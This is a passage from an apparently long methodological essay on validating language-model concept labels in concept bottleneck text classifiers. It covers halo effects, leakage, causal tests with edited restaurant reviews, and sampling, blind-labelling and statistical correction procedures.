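| Service and tone conflict | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

Both annotators agree with people 90 per cent of the time. Chance agreement is 50 per cent, so both have a kappa of (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8, even though one of them never measures service.

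Now suppose that the ratings follow the tone exactly, with four stars for a positive review and two for a negative one, and that service is the classifier's only concept. With the tone annotator's labels, the fitted weight is 1 and every prediction is right. With perfect service labels, the weight is 0.8 and the mean squared error is 0.36. A developer who chose the annotator by the classifier's accuracy would therefore prefer the tone annotator to one who labeled service perfectly.

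The classifier attributes all 500 two-star ratings to poor service. That label is correct for 450 of the reviews and wrong for the other 50, where the service was good. But the explanation is wrong for all 500, because even in the 450 the classifier would still have predicted two stars if the service had been good, unless that had changed the tone of the whole review.

It would be unusual for a language model to ignore the service entirely, but the halo effect is a milder form of the same error. If an annotator judges the service by the review's tone in half of the reviews and labels it correctly in the rest, it agrees with people 95 per cent of the time overall but only 50 per cent of the time when tone and service conflict.

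*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured halo in language models that scored school essays on several traits. Halo here is how strongly an essay's trait scores still move together after a statistical model accounts for the essay's quality. It averaged 0.26 across the language models, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. People at first seemed to show less, between 0.00 and 0.26. But a joint analysis of the same human raters and the language models on the same traits raised the people's figures to between 0.36 and 0.59, and people then showed more halo than the models. The paper concludes that figures from different studies can't be compared, including those from its own original plan. So there is good reason to expect some halo from any annotator, but little basis for saying whether models or people have more.

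A common precaution is to ask about one concept at a time, as Text Bottleneck Models do. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also does this, following earlier advice about halo effects. Asking separately should keep an answer about the food from influencing the next answer about the service. But the annotator still reads the whole review each time, so its tone could influence every answer.

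### Scores that carry more than their labels

People usually check concept labels as categories, such as positive or negative. In C3M and many other classifiers, the prediction layer instead receives a graded score, and the exact value can contain information that the category doesn't.

In an extreme case, a classifier has two concepts, "service quality" and "staff friendliness", and people give both the same label in every review. The ratings depend only on the food, whose quality is unrelated to the service. The friendliness score is +1 for friendly staff and −1 for unfriendly staff. The service score is 0.7 for good service and −0.7 for bad, plus 0.2 if the food is good or minus 0.2 if it is bad. The classifier predicts a rating of 3 + 5·(service) − 3.5·(friendliness).

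| Service | Food | Service score | Friendliness score | Predicted stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 0.9 | 1 | 4 |
| Good | Bad | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Bad | Good | −0.5 | −1 | 4 |
| Bad | Bad | −0.9 | −1 | 2 |

The sign of each score always matches the human label, so both concepts have a kappa of 1. But the predictions depend entirely on the food, which isn't one of the concepts. In the second row, the explanation for a two-star prediction is that the staff's friendliness took away 3.5 stars. Weights of 5 and −3.5 would make most people suspicious, but a classifier with thirty overlapping concepts could spread the same effect over many small weights.

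Debole and colleagues point out that even perfect concept accuracy does not rule out this problem, called leakage. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026), also about images, makes the same point more cautiously. In Debole and colleagues' celebrity photographs, the expert-labelled concepts that seemed to leak the most information about the person's recorded gender were "big lips" and "bald".

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured concept accuracy and leakage together, including on two datasets of text alone. For a concept with reference value c and predicted score ĉ, and a final label y, their measure of task leakage is

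max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y)).

H(y) is the uncertainty about the final label, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Leakage is therefore the share of uncertainty about the final label that the score removes, minus the share that the true concept would remove. For the service score in the table above, leakage is 1, because the food can be read exactly from the four values and the true service label carries no information about it.

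The next table gives Moreau and colleagues' results on DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries to sort by topic, for the larger of the two models they tried. Concept error is the typical distance between the predicted and reference scores. CT-CBM is Bhan and colleagues' method, and f-CBM is Moreau and colleagues' method, which penalizes leakage during training. In independent training, the prediction layer learns only from the reference scores, not the predicted ones.

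| Method | Task accuracy | Concept error | Task leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 98.1% | 0.035 | 0.042 |
| CT-CBM | 99.0% | 0.040 | 0.089 |
| f-CBM | 98.9% | 0.041 | 0.007 |

CT-CBM and f-CBM match the reference scores equally well, but CT-CBM leaks about 13 times as much as f-CBM. The method with the lowest concept error leaks six times as much as f-CBM. The concept errors do not predict these differences in leakage.

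Poor agreement with the reference labels is still a reason to expect leakage, even though good agreement doesn't rule it out. With the smaller model, CT-CBM had a much larger concept error than f-CBM (0.184 against 0.069) and far more leakage (0.448 against 0.003). In a separate experiment on news articles with photographs, Moreau and colleagues found that poorly detected concepts leaked more than the others. A small language model supplied the reference labels for DBpedia, so the results show only that a classifier can match a fixed set of labels and still leak, not how closely any of these classifiers match people.

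On the news articles with photographs, the researchers also replaced predicted scores with reference ones. Only f-CBM kept improving as they corrected more concepts. CT-CBM got worse, presumably because the corrections removed information that its prediction layer had been using. One of their examples is the concept "athletic performance". Early in training, its scores were correctly high for sports articles, but they also differed between articles about food, music and technology, where it is equally irrelevant.

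Some researchers, including Saralajew and colleagues, regard some leakage as harmless or even necessary when the concepts are incomplete. Four concepts can't express everything that affects a restaurant's rating, so the remaining information either gets in through their scores or is lost. This is a fair defence of the predictions, but the explanation still wrongly attributes the rating to service when the information was about the price of the wine.

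### Labels that follow the answer

The final label can also influence the concept labels directly. Sun and colleagues deliberately set concept scores to zero for texts of the wrong class. Less obviously, an annotator may see the star rating, or read a phrase like "would give zero stars if I could", and infer the label for service from it.

In the standard set of bird photographs, the usual concept labels are decided by majority vote and are the same for every photograph of a species, even if the bird has its back to the camera. A classifier that recognises the species can therefore match every label without examining any of the concepts. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels match what annotators recorded for the individual photographs only about 82 per cent of the time, yet the classifiers they tested matched the species-wide labels about 95 per cent of the time. Some of the individual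 records are careless, so an attentive viewer would probably match the labels slightly more than 82 per cent of the time. Still, a classifier that judged each photograph by what was visible would be unlikely to reach 95 per cent.

They then blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes. In the concept embedding model, this lowered the concept's score, which runs from 0 to 1, by only 0.034 on average. Blurring a random region lowered it by half as much. Blurring the described part also changed the predicted species in 19.4 per cent of cases, so it did remove something the classifier was using. In another classifier, which they restricted to small patches of each photograph, the scores for wing, body and tail concepts were often based on the head. The head indicates the species, much as the tone of a review indicates its star rating.

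### Errors in the reviews that matter

Errors can also be concentrated in the cases where the label matters most. Suppose the service label affects the star rating in only 100 of 1,000 reviews, because the food and other concepts settle the rating in the rest. An annotator mislabels the service in 50 reviews, all of them among those 100. Agreement is 95 per cent and, with balanced labels, kappa is 0.9. But in the 100 reviews where the service label affects the rating, it is right only half the time, which is no better than chance.

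This could easily happen, because the service tends to decide the rating in mixed reviews, and mixed reviews are hard to label. In the robot experiment by Skirzyński and colleagues, the language model's mistakes about knees had this effect. (Random errors, as the previous section showed, cause a different problem by giving one concept credit for another.)

### Can better procedures rescue the argument?

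Defenders of agreement can answer each of these objections with a change in procedure.

Rounding every score to a hard label removes any information in the decimals, but not information about the answer that the hard labels themselves contain. In the friendliness example, rounding would remove the food from the predictions completely. It would not change the tone annotator's labels, which were already hard. When Saralajew and colleagues rounded their concept embedding model's scores to yes or no, a linear layer could still recover the bird species 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69.7 per cent before rounding. With labels for individual photographs, rounding lowered the figure from 52.2 to 38.8 per cent.

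Independent training keeps stray information out of the weights in a different way, since the prediction layer never learns to use the quirks of the predicted scores. However, it can lower accuracy. On AG News, a set of news articles, Moreau and colleagues' smaller classifier was 86.6 per cent accurate with independent training and 90.6 per cent with their own method.

Researchers can easily leave the task out of the annotator's prompt. In a Text Bottleneck Model, the scoring prompt contains the text and the concept entry but no star rating. Researchers could also delete phrases such as "two stars" from the reviews. But they can't remove the tone without rewriting the whole text, and a model that reads restaurant reviews can infer that the task concerns whether the customer was happy.

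The best reply is to test the annotator on texts where the cues conflict. On ten reviews where the tone and the service point in opposite directions, the tone annotator gets none right and the careless annotator gets about nine. A random sample of 100 reviews would contain about ten such cases, enough to reveal the problem if someone scored them separately, but the problem is not visible in the overall figure.

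Testing agreement on texts that separate service from its likely substitutes rules out only the cues that the researcher thought of. An annotator can pass this test and still lower the service score whenever a reviewer complains about the bill. But agreement on such texts is decent evidence that the score measures service, and a kappa of 0.8 on them can be stronger evidence than 0.9 on a random sample.

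### When agreement is low and the explanation is accurate

Low agreement does not make an explanation unfaithful, either. Suppose the tone annotator labels a set of reviews where tone and service are mostly unrelated, so agreement on service is very low. The explanation for a two-star prediction still correctly reports a score of −1 and a weight of 1, which together take away one star. Renaming the concept "overall tone" would make the explanation accurate for its reader too, without changing the classifier.

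Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to test faithfulness separately from plausibility. They argue that faithfulness tests shouldn't use human judgements of an explanation's quality, because people who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. They also argue against using human reference labels, because an explanation has to describe wrong predictions as well as right ones.

GPT-4 might label the service positive in a sarcastic review such as "Wonderful waiter, he only forgot us twice", leading the classifier to predict four stars. A faithful explanation would report the positive label, because that label produced the prediction. Replacing it with the human label, "negative", would make the explanation more sensible but less faithful. By this standard, agreement with people doesn't measure faithfulness.

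That seems right about the numbers in a concept explanation, but the explanation also names the concept. Much of the work that Jacovi and Goldberg discuss explains a prediction by highlighting words in the text, which involves no concept label that could be wrong. A concept explanation makes a claim in ordinary language, for example about "service", and only people's use of that word can settle what the claim means. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) finds a similar problem even with highlights, which can describe the model's behaviour correctly and still mislead because people also read intentions into them.

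Papers on concept bottleneck models don't all use "faithful" in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Moreau and colleagues quote nearly the same definition, but then require a faithful explanation to have accurately detected concepts and scores free of leakage. Bhan and colleagues likewise describe explanations as unfaithful when concept detection is unreliable. Low agreement counts directly against faithfulness in this broader sense, but in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense it shows only that the concept needs a new name or a better annotator, and the explanation of the classifier's arithmetic is still accurate.

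Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because someone can almost always find a counterexample to a claim of perfect faithfulness. They suggest asking on which tasks and kinds of input an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. This suits concept labels, because the same method can be trustworthy on one task and not on another. For example, GPT-4's agreement with students was high on restaurant reviews but poor on news articles.

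### What people judged in tests of "faithfulness"

Sun and colleagues report a large, two-part human evaluation of what they call faithfulness, but neither part quite measures faithfulness.

In the first, "activation faithfulness", workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a concept and the five texts that scored highest for it. They rated how well the concept and the texts agreed, from 1 to 5. The table compares the average ratings with those for five randomly chosen texts.

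| Dataset | Classifier's top texts | Random texts |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 4.07 | 3.40 |
| Yelp reviews | 4.00 | 3.53 |
| News (AG News) | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 4.07 | 2.80 |
| Average | 4.03 | 3.15 |

A larger repetition gave 3.92 and 3.08. (The paper's summary puts the improvement at 1.39 times the random baseline, but these averages give about 1.3.)

This check is a form of agreement, since it tests whether the concept's name fits the texts. But it covers only the top five texts for each of the five or ten most strongly activated concepts in each dataset, where the classifier is most likely to be right, and leaves out the reviews in the middle of the range. The tone annotator would probably pass, because delighted reviews usually praise the staff. Random Yelp reviews scored 3.53, so a score of 4.00 is not much better.

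In the second part, "contribution faithfulness", workers saw a text that the classifier had labelled correctly and two explanations, each a list of five concepts. The first list contained the concepts that had contributed most to the prediction, and the other was chosen at random from the same set of concepts. The workers preferred the first list. They also preferred the lists from classifiers whose scores Sun and colleagues had corrected with the final label.

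These workers did not know how the classifier had reached its prediction, so they could judge only whether an explanation was plausible. A random list of concepts for a positive review will often include complaints, so any list of five compliments should be rated higher, whether or not the classifier used them. The correction with the final label removes complaints from positive training reviews, which is likely to improve ratings for the same reason.

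In one of the paper's examples, a Yelp reviewer praises a restaurant's food, helpful staff and reasonably priced sushi. The concepts behind the positive prediction include "Welcoming and friendly staff", "Delicious food" and "Great warranty and support". The last makes no sense for a restaurant, but if it contributed to the prediction, a faithful explanation should include it. In that case, removing it would raise the workers' ratings but make the explanation less accurate.

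Sun and colleagues report better evidence elsewhere in the paper. They tested directly whether the score for "overpriced" affected predictions by removing the concept from the Yelp classifier, and 2,726 test predictions changed from negative to positive. Another language model judged that 2,162 of those reviews, or 79 per cent, did complain about prices, which suggests that the score was related to prices. But the paper doesn't report how many of the other negative reviews complain about prices, and if most of them do, 79 per cent is not unusually high.

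In *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026), students compared pairs of explanations from image classifiers and chose the more useful one. They saw the image, the correct class, both predictions and both lists of concepts. All three raters agreed on only 31 per cent of the 900 comparisons. A panel of five models now ranks new classifiers, and its combined scores matched about 71 per cent of people's clear preferences. Karadag and colleagues say this method measures explanation quality, not faithfulness. That is fair, because raters who know the right answer will tend to favour concepts that fit it, and so will a panel chosen for its agreement with them.

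### A causal test with edited reviews

CEBaB's pairs of reviews, which differ in one aspect, allow a test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of an explanation. Abraham and colleagues run the classifier on both reviews and take the difference:

actual effect = N(x′) − N(x)

where x is one review, x′ is the other, and N is the classifier's output, a probability for each star rating. An explanation method has to predict this difference without seeing the second review. Its error is the average distance between the predicted and actual effects. Abraham and colleagues used three kinds of distance, which compare the direction of the effects, their size, or both together.

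A faithful explanation describes how the classifier behaves, even where that differs from the truth about restaurants. When the service in a review changed from negative to positive, the rating predicted by BERT, one of the classifiers tested, rose by 1.42 stars on average, while people's ratings rose by 0.98. For food, the increases were much closer, at 1.90 and 1.84. A faithful explanation of BERT has to report the exaggerated effect of service, although 0.98 would be the more sensible answer.

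They tested six published methods for explaining ordinary classifiers and a simple baseline. To predict how the classifier's output would change if the rude waiter became friendly, the baseline finds another customer's review with the desired labels (good food, good ambiance, good service, no mention of noise). It then subtracts the classifier's output for the original review from the output for that one. For BERT, the baseline beat almost every other method. One method tied with it on direction, and only one other was best on any of the three distances.

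The baseline had advantages that make the result less damning. It used the direction of the aspect's change and predicted labels for all four aspects, while several of the other methods used neither. Two of the methods could estimate the effect of removing an aspect but not of reversing it. Still, the methods were respectable and the task was easy by the field's standards, so the result is a good reason not to trust an explanation just because it looks right.

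None of the six methods was a concept bottleneck model. The closest was the S-Learner, which fits a simple equation that predicts the classifier's output from the concept labels, much as a prediction layer does. It did best on one of the distances but did not tie for best on direction. The S-Learner still has to imitate a separate classifier, whereas in a bottleneck model the equation is the classifier, so the test can only fail because of the concept scores.

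If wⱼ is the weight of concept j and Δⱼ is the change in its score between the two reviews, the actual change in the prediction is Σ wⱼΔⱼ. Suppose an edit changes the lobster from excellent to terrible and leaves the decor and the waiter alone. The food score should fall from +1 to −1, which lowers the rating by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, from 3.9 to 2.1. If the sourer tone also makes the annotator change the ambiance from "positive" to "unknown", the rating falls by another 0.5, to 1.6. This extra half star is the size of the halo effect, in the same units as the explanation.

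The tone annotator also fails this test. The lobster review is positive overall whether or not the waiter is friendly, so the annotator's service score is +1 either way. The explanation implies that making the waiter friendly should raise the rating by one star, but the prediction doesn't change. The same annotator would pass on a review where the waiter's manners change the overall tone. Edits to the service alone could therefore miss the problem, so the test also needs edits to the food.

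The recent studies that measure concept accuracy together with leakage or causal effects use images, machine-made reference labels, or both. CEBaB has human labels and edited pairs, so it can be used to measure both concept accuracy and causal effects on the same restaurant reviews.

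## How should a model's concept labels be checked?

The basic check is to have people label some of the same texts and compare their labels with the model's. Few projects have the resources to have people label a whole collection, so the result depends on which texts they label. It also depends on what they can see while labeling.

### Which texts to label

For an overall estimate, the sample should be random. If a person and the model agree on a share p of n random texts, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

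1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n).

Agreement of 80 per cent on 100 texts has a 95 per cent margin of error of 1.96·√(0.8·0.2/100) = 0.078, or about plus or minus 8 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many texts. Kappa is less precise. For a yes-or-no concept with balanced labels, the same 100 texts give a kappa of 0.60 with a margin of about 0.16, so the true value could be 0.45 or 0.75.

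Checking a rare label takes more examples of it than a random sample supplies. In Tan and colleagues' restaurant reviews, people labelled noise as negative in 12.6 per cent of reviews, so 100 random reviews would contain about 13 complaints about noise. If the model labelled 80 per cent of those correctly, the margin of error on that figure would be about 22 percentage points either way.

The solution is to sample extra texts with the rare label and reweight the results. Suppose a model labels 100 of 1,000 reviews as negative about noise. People label 50 of those and 50 of the other 900, and they agree with the model on 30 of the first group (60 per cent) and 48 of the second (96 per cent). Weighting each group by its share of the collection gives an estimated agreement of 0.1·0.60 + 0.9·0.96 = 0.924, or about 92 per cent. The plain average, 78 per cent, is wrong for the collection because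 it gives the rare label half the weight instead of a tenth. The weighted estimate's margin of error is about 5 points, much the same as for 100 random reviews, but the check covers 50 negative labels instead of about ten. Kappa needs the same weights, because oversampling changes how common each label is in the sample.

Sampling by the model's own labels is better for finding the model's false alarms than for finding the complaints it missed, which are scattered among the other 900 reviews. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, used one model's scores to include more of a rare kind of reply in a sample of 60. The sample was meant to assess agreement across low and high scores, not to estimate how common such replies are.

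Researchers can also oversample contested texts, such as those that several models label differently or those whose opinion of the service conflicts with their overall tone. Checking these texts finds more errors per hour of human work, but it overstates the model's error rate unless the results are reweighted.

### Hiding the model's answers

People who see the model's label first may accept it when they would otherwise have chosen another. In a small test, *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) compared labelling with and without the model's labels in view. Two annotators checked DeepSeek-V3's labels for 24 qualities, such as "funny" and "trustworthy", on 40 Polish texts. When they could see the labels, they agreed with the model and with each other 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Without them, agreement was only slightly lower and the work took about 50 per cent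 longer, so the researchers went back to showing the labels for another 160 texts.

That is weak support for showing the labels, because the paper gives no figure for the drop and two people are too few to show how annotators generally react.

The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues was much larger and had the opposite result. Five crowdworkers labelled each of 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. Some groups saw suggestions from GPT-4, and a control group saw none. When labels needed the agreement of at least three of the five workers, the overlap between the crowd's labels and GPT-4's was 40 per cent without suggestions and 81 to 87 per cent with them. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when measured against labels from people who had not seen its suggestions, and 0.79 against labels from people who had.

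The suggestions also changed how common a concept appeared to be. By majority vote, annotators who worked without suggestions found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while those who saw suggestions found 19. Failure rates on simple comprehension questions didn't change significantly, so such questions would not have exposed the problem.

These concepts were subjective, and the crowdworkers often disagreed even without seeing suggestions. People would probably be harder to sway on a less subjective question, such as whether a review praises the food. But a researcher can't know in advance how much a suggestion will sway people, and the extra time for blind labelling is manageable for a sample of 100 texts. Showing suggestions is easier to defend for training data, provided that the researcher has a separate sample labelled blind for testing.

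### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for deciding, yes or no, whether a model can take a human annotator's place. An agreement figure isn't enough to decide this. The procedure takes each human annotator in turn and compares how well the model and that person match the remaining annotators.

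1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 random texts, and so does the model.
2. Set one person aside. For each text, find the share of the other people who gave the model's label, and the share who gave the held-out person's label. If the others both called the service negative, the model agreed and the held-out person answered "unknown", the model scores 1 and the person scores 0.
3. Let ρ(model) be the proportion of texts on which the model scores at least as high as the person, and ρ(person) the proportion on which the person scores at least as high as the model. Ties count towards both.
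4. Test whether ρ(model) > ρ(person) − ε, where ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost. The test statistic is t = (d − ε)/(s/√n), where d = ρ(person) − ρ(model), n is the number of texts and s is the standard deviation of the differences on individual texts. A sufficiently negative t counts as a win for the model.
5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

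Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. This choice can change the result. If, on 100 texts, the model is closer to the others on 9, the held-out person is closer on 11, and they tie on 80, then ρ(model) is 0.89 and ρ(person) is 0.91. With an ε of 0.2, t is −4.0 and the model wins easily. With an ε of 0.1, t is −1.8, which isn't low enough after the correction for three annotators. In the paper's data, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. Passing against experts therefore means that the model is good enough for its price, but not necessarily as good as an expert.

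Five of six models from 2024 passed on CEBaB's four aspects, with ten crowdworkers and an ε of 0.1. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro won against nine of the ten workers, and the small Mistral model won against one.

The test has a serious weakness with rare concepts, because a program can pass without ever finding them. Suppose a concept appears in one text in twenty, and three people each label 90 per cent of texts correctly, with independent errors. A program that always answers "no" will be closer to the other two people's labels than the held-out person is on about 8 per cent of texts and further away on about 4 per cent, so it should pass comfortably. Calderon and colleagues found a similar case in a dataset of summary ratings, where people gave the top score for consistency 89 per cent of the time. The only model that passed on consistency was Mistral, which also gave mostly top scores. They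 recommend testing each concept separately and propose a reweighting for unbalanced labels.

A successor largely avoids this weakness. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, draw three human labels for each text, replace one at random with the model's, and compare Krippendorff's alpha before and after. They repeat this on many resampled sets of texts. The model passes if, in at least 95 per cent of them,

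alpha(with the model) + 0.1·(1 − alpha(people only)) > alpha(people only).

In the example above, alpha is about 0.25 for the three people and falls to about 0.09 when the program that always answers "no" replaces one of them. This drop of about 0.16 is larger than the allowed 0.075, so the program fails.

The newer test also doesn't need the same people to label every text, so it suits crowdsourced data. In simulations with 100 texts, it accepted 88 per cent of the models that were more accurate than people and fewer than 5 per cent of those that were less accurate. Results on a set of photographs with known correct labels provide some confirmation. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

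All 11 text models passed on CEBaB, including one with only three billion parameters, so testing them on ordinary restaurant concepts does little to help choose between them. But across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed in 71 of 201 cases with the standard prompt.

Both tests measure agreement with people, so neither can detect an error that the model shares with them. A pass also means little unless the human annotators agree reasonably well with each other. Omar and colleagues found that random answers could pass when the annotators' alpha was below 0.1, and they recommend their test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A model can also pass overall but agree poorly with one group of people. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against the whole pool of annotators, but three of them failed against the Latinx annotators alone.

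### Sending experts to the disputed texts

When a model's labels agree poorly with people's, it often makes sense to examine the codebook first. Nakamura and colleagues recommend that researchers label a small random sample themselves, then run several models and review the texts on which the models disagree. They would exclude models that agree with people much less than people agree with one another, because a weak model may disagree for reasons unrelated to the codebook.

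He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested how experts can best use such disputes. Two education researchers had spent six months developing a codebook for what tutors do in online lessons, with 29 kinds of action and a "none" label. He and colleagues went back to the earliest version and had six models from different companies apply it to 6,595 tutor utterances. They measured disagreement on each utterance as

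D = −Σ p·log₂(p) / log₂(6)

where p is the share of models that chose a given label. D is 0 if all six models agree, 0.39 if they split three to three, and 1 if each gives a different label.

The experts then tried three ways of resolving the disputes, each covering 12 labels. They edited a model's proposed changes to the codebook, answered a model's questions about the codebook's rules, or labelled disputed utterances and explained their choices. For the last method, each expert labelled 60 utterances without seeing the models' labels. GPT-5.6 Sol turned the experts' answers or explanations into a new codebook. The original six models then applied each codebook to 4,032 other utterances that the experts had already labelled.

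| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest version | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the model's revisions (best version) | 0.9 hours | 53.7% |
| Experts answered questions (best version) | 3.0 hours | 60.5% |
| Experts labelled and explained disputed utterances | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own version after six months | About 300 hours, for the whole project | 57.8% |

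Editing the model's revisions barely improved the results. The model had to guess which side of a disputed boundary the experts would choose, and correcting its wording evidently gave it little information about that choice. Labelling and explaining helped most on the ten labels where the models disagreed most, raising F1 from 0.30 to 0.57.

The study suggests that experts who already know their material can pass on more of it by explaining hard cases than by editing instructions. It does not show that three hours can replace six months, because the experts did the short tasks after finishing the long project. Their explanations drew on everything they had learned from it, including from labelling the test utterances. The paper also covers only one project with two experts, who did the three tasks in the same order, with labelling last.

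Comparing models also can't reveal mistakes that all of them make, such as missing most of the Judgement in the TED talks. People should therefore check some randomly chosen texts, including ones on which every model agrees. The final check needs new texts, because a codebook revised to settle particular cases will do unusually well on those cases.

### Bounds for texts that stay ambiguous

Some texts remain ambiguous under any reasonable codebook. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range for these instead of forcing each one into a category. Suppose that 30 of 100 texts clearly contain a concept, 50 clearly don't, and 20 could go either way. If all 20 count as "no", the share is 30 per cent, and if all count as "yes", it is 50 per cent. In symbols,

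lower bound = (1/N)·Σ (1 − Aᵢ)·yᵢ

upper bound = lower bound + (1/N)·Σ Aᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if text i has the concept, and Aᵢ is 1 if the text is ambiguous. The range is not a margin of error, and labelling more texts won't narrow it.

For a large collection, people judge ambiguity only in a random sample, and disagreement between models is a rough guide to the rest. If models disagree on 15 per cent of all texts and 16 per cent of the sample, and people mark 20 per cent of the sample as ambiguous, the estimated share of ambiguous texts in the collection is 15 + (20 − 16) = 19 per cent. This is also the width of the range. Nakamura and colleagues advise marking a text as ambiguous when in doubt, because missing ambiguous texts makes the range too narrow.

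One study used language models to label 4,525 passages from UN speeches, to see which countries present climate change as a security threat. The researchers checked a random sample of 200 passages and judged 24 ambiguous, even with an improved codebook. An ordinary regression on the models' labels gave precise estimates, but choosing different defensible labels for the ambiguous passages could reverse the sign of an estimated effect.

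The same idea works for a single prediction. "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" could be labeled negative or "unknown" for ambiance. With the invented weights from the lobster example and every other concept unknown, the predicted rating is 2.5 stars if the label is negative and 3 if it is "unknown". Showing both ratings would be more honest than picking one. Bounds on the weights are harder to compute, because changing one concept label can affect the weights of all related concepts.

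### Correcting estimates with human labels

If most texts do have a right answer, a small human-labelled sample can correct totals and averages based on a model's labels. Two well-known methods are design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference. For a simple share, the basic idea is to take the model's figure for the whole collection and add its average error in the human sample:

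corrected share = (1/N)·Σ [mᵢ + (Sᵢ/πᵢ)·(hᵢ − mᵢ)].

Here mᵢ is the model's label and hᵢ is the human label (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). Sᵢ is 1 if a person labelled the text, and πᵢ is the text's chance of being sampled. Dividing by πᵢ reweights the sample when researchers have oversampled rare or contested texts.

Suppose a model marks 30 per cent of 10,000 reviews as complaints about service. In a random sample of 200 of those reviews, it marks 31 per cent and people mark 25 per cent. The corrected estimate is 30 + (25 − 31) = 24 per cent. If the sample contains 16 false alarms and four missed complaints, the margin of error is about 4.4 points, compared with 6 points for the 200 human labels alone. Although the model's labels are biased, combining them with the human sample gives an estimate about as precise as one from 370 human labels. The gain would be smaller if the model's errors were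 more scattered.

The same approach can correct regression coefficients, and a prediction layer is usually a regression. In the earlier example, food alone determined the stars, but labelling errors gave food a weight of 0.67 and service a weight of 0.28. With enough human labels, the correction would bring these weights close to their true values of 1 and 0.

But putting the corrected weights into the classifier would make its predictions worse, because new reviews would still come with faulty food labels, and the distorted weights predict better from those. The corrected weights describe how ratings depend on what people mean by "food" and "service". If they differ greatly from the weights the classifier uses to turn its scores into predictions, that is a useful warning that its explanations credit the wrong concepts.

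The correction also doesn't change individual labels, so a review with a wrong service label still gets a wrong explanation, even if the total for the collection is now right. It treats the human labels as correct, so if people share a bias against a dialect, the corrected figures will have it too. Nakamura and colleagues add that these methods assume one true label for each text, which is why design-based supervised learning gave a much narrower result than their bounds for the UN speeches.

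### What each check costs

| Check | Human work | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| One person labels 100 random texts blind | 100 labels per concept | Agreement, to within about 8 points |
| Three people label the same 100 texts blind | 300 labels per concept | Human-human agreement, and whether the model could replace one of the three |
| Extra texts with a rare label | About 50 texts per label | How far to trust that label |
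| Experts label and explain disputed texts | About three hours each for two experts | Better rules, but no estimate of agreement |
| People mark ambiguous texts | About 200 random texts | The range of results that defensible labels allow |
| Statistical correction | None beyond a random sample | Less biased totals and coefficients, but no better individual labels |

It is best to start by having three people label 100 random texts blind, because the same labels can be used for the agreement figures, the replacement test and the correction. This isn't expensive for simple concepts. At the rate Donhauser and colleagues paid three crowdworkers, labelling 100 sentences for five concepts would cost about £41. Checking a classifier with thirty concepts would cost about £250 at the same rate per concept, though full reviews may cost more because they take longer to read than sentences.

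Experts cost far more, so their time should go to the concepts that affect predictions most and to disputes that a clearer rule could settle. The replacement tests take almost no extra work once the labels exist, but they add little for concepts where even small models pass them. Bounds are worth the extra reading for conclusions about a whole collection, especially if there are enough ambiguous texts to change those conclusions.

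Finding out whether a concept score carries information besides the concept into the prediction requires tests on edited texts. These checks can't detect that, even with more labels.
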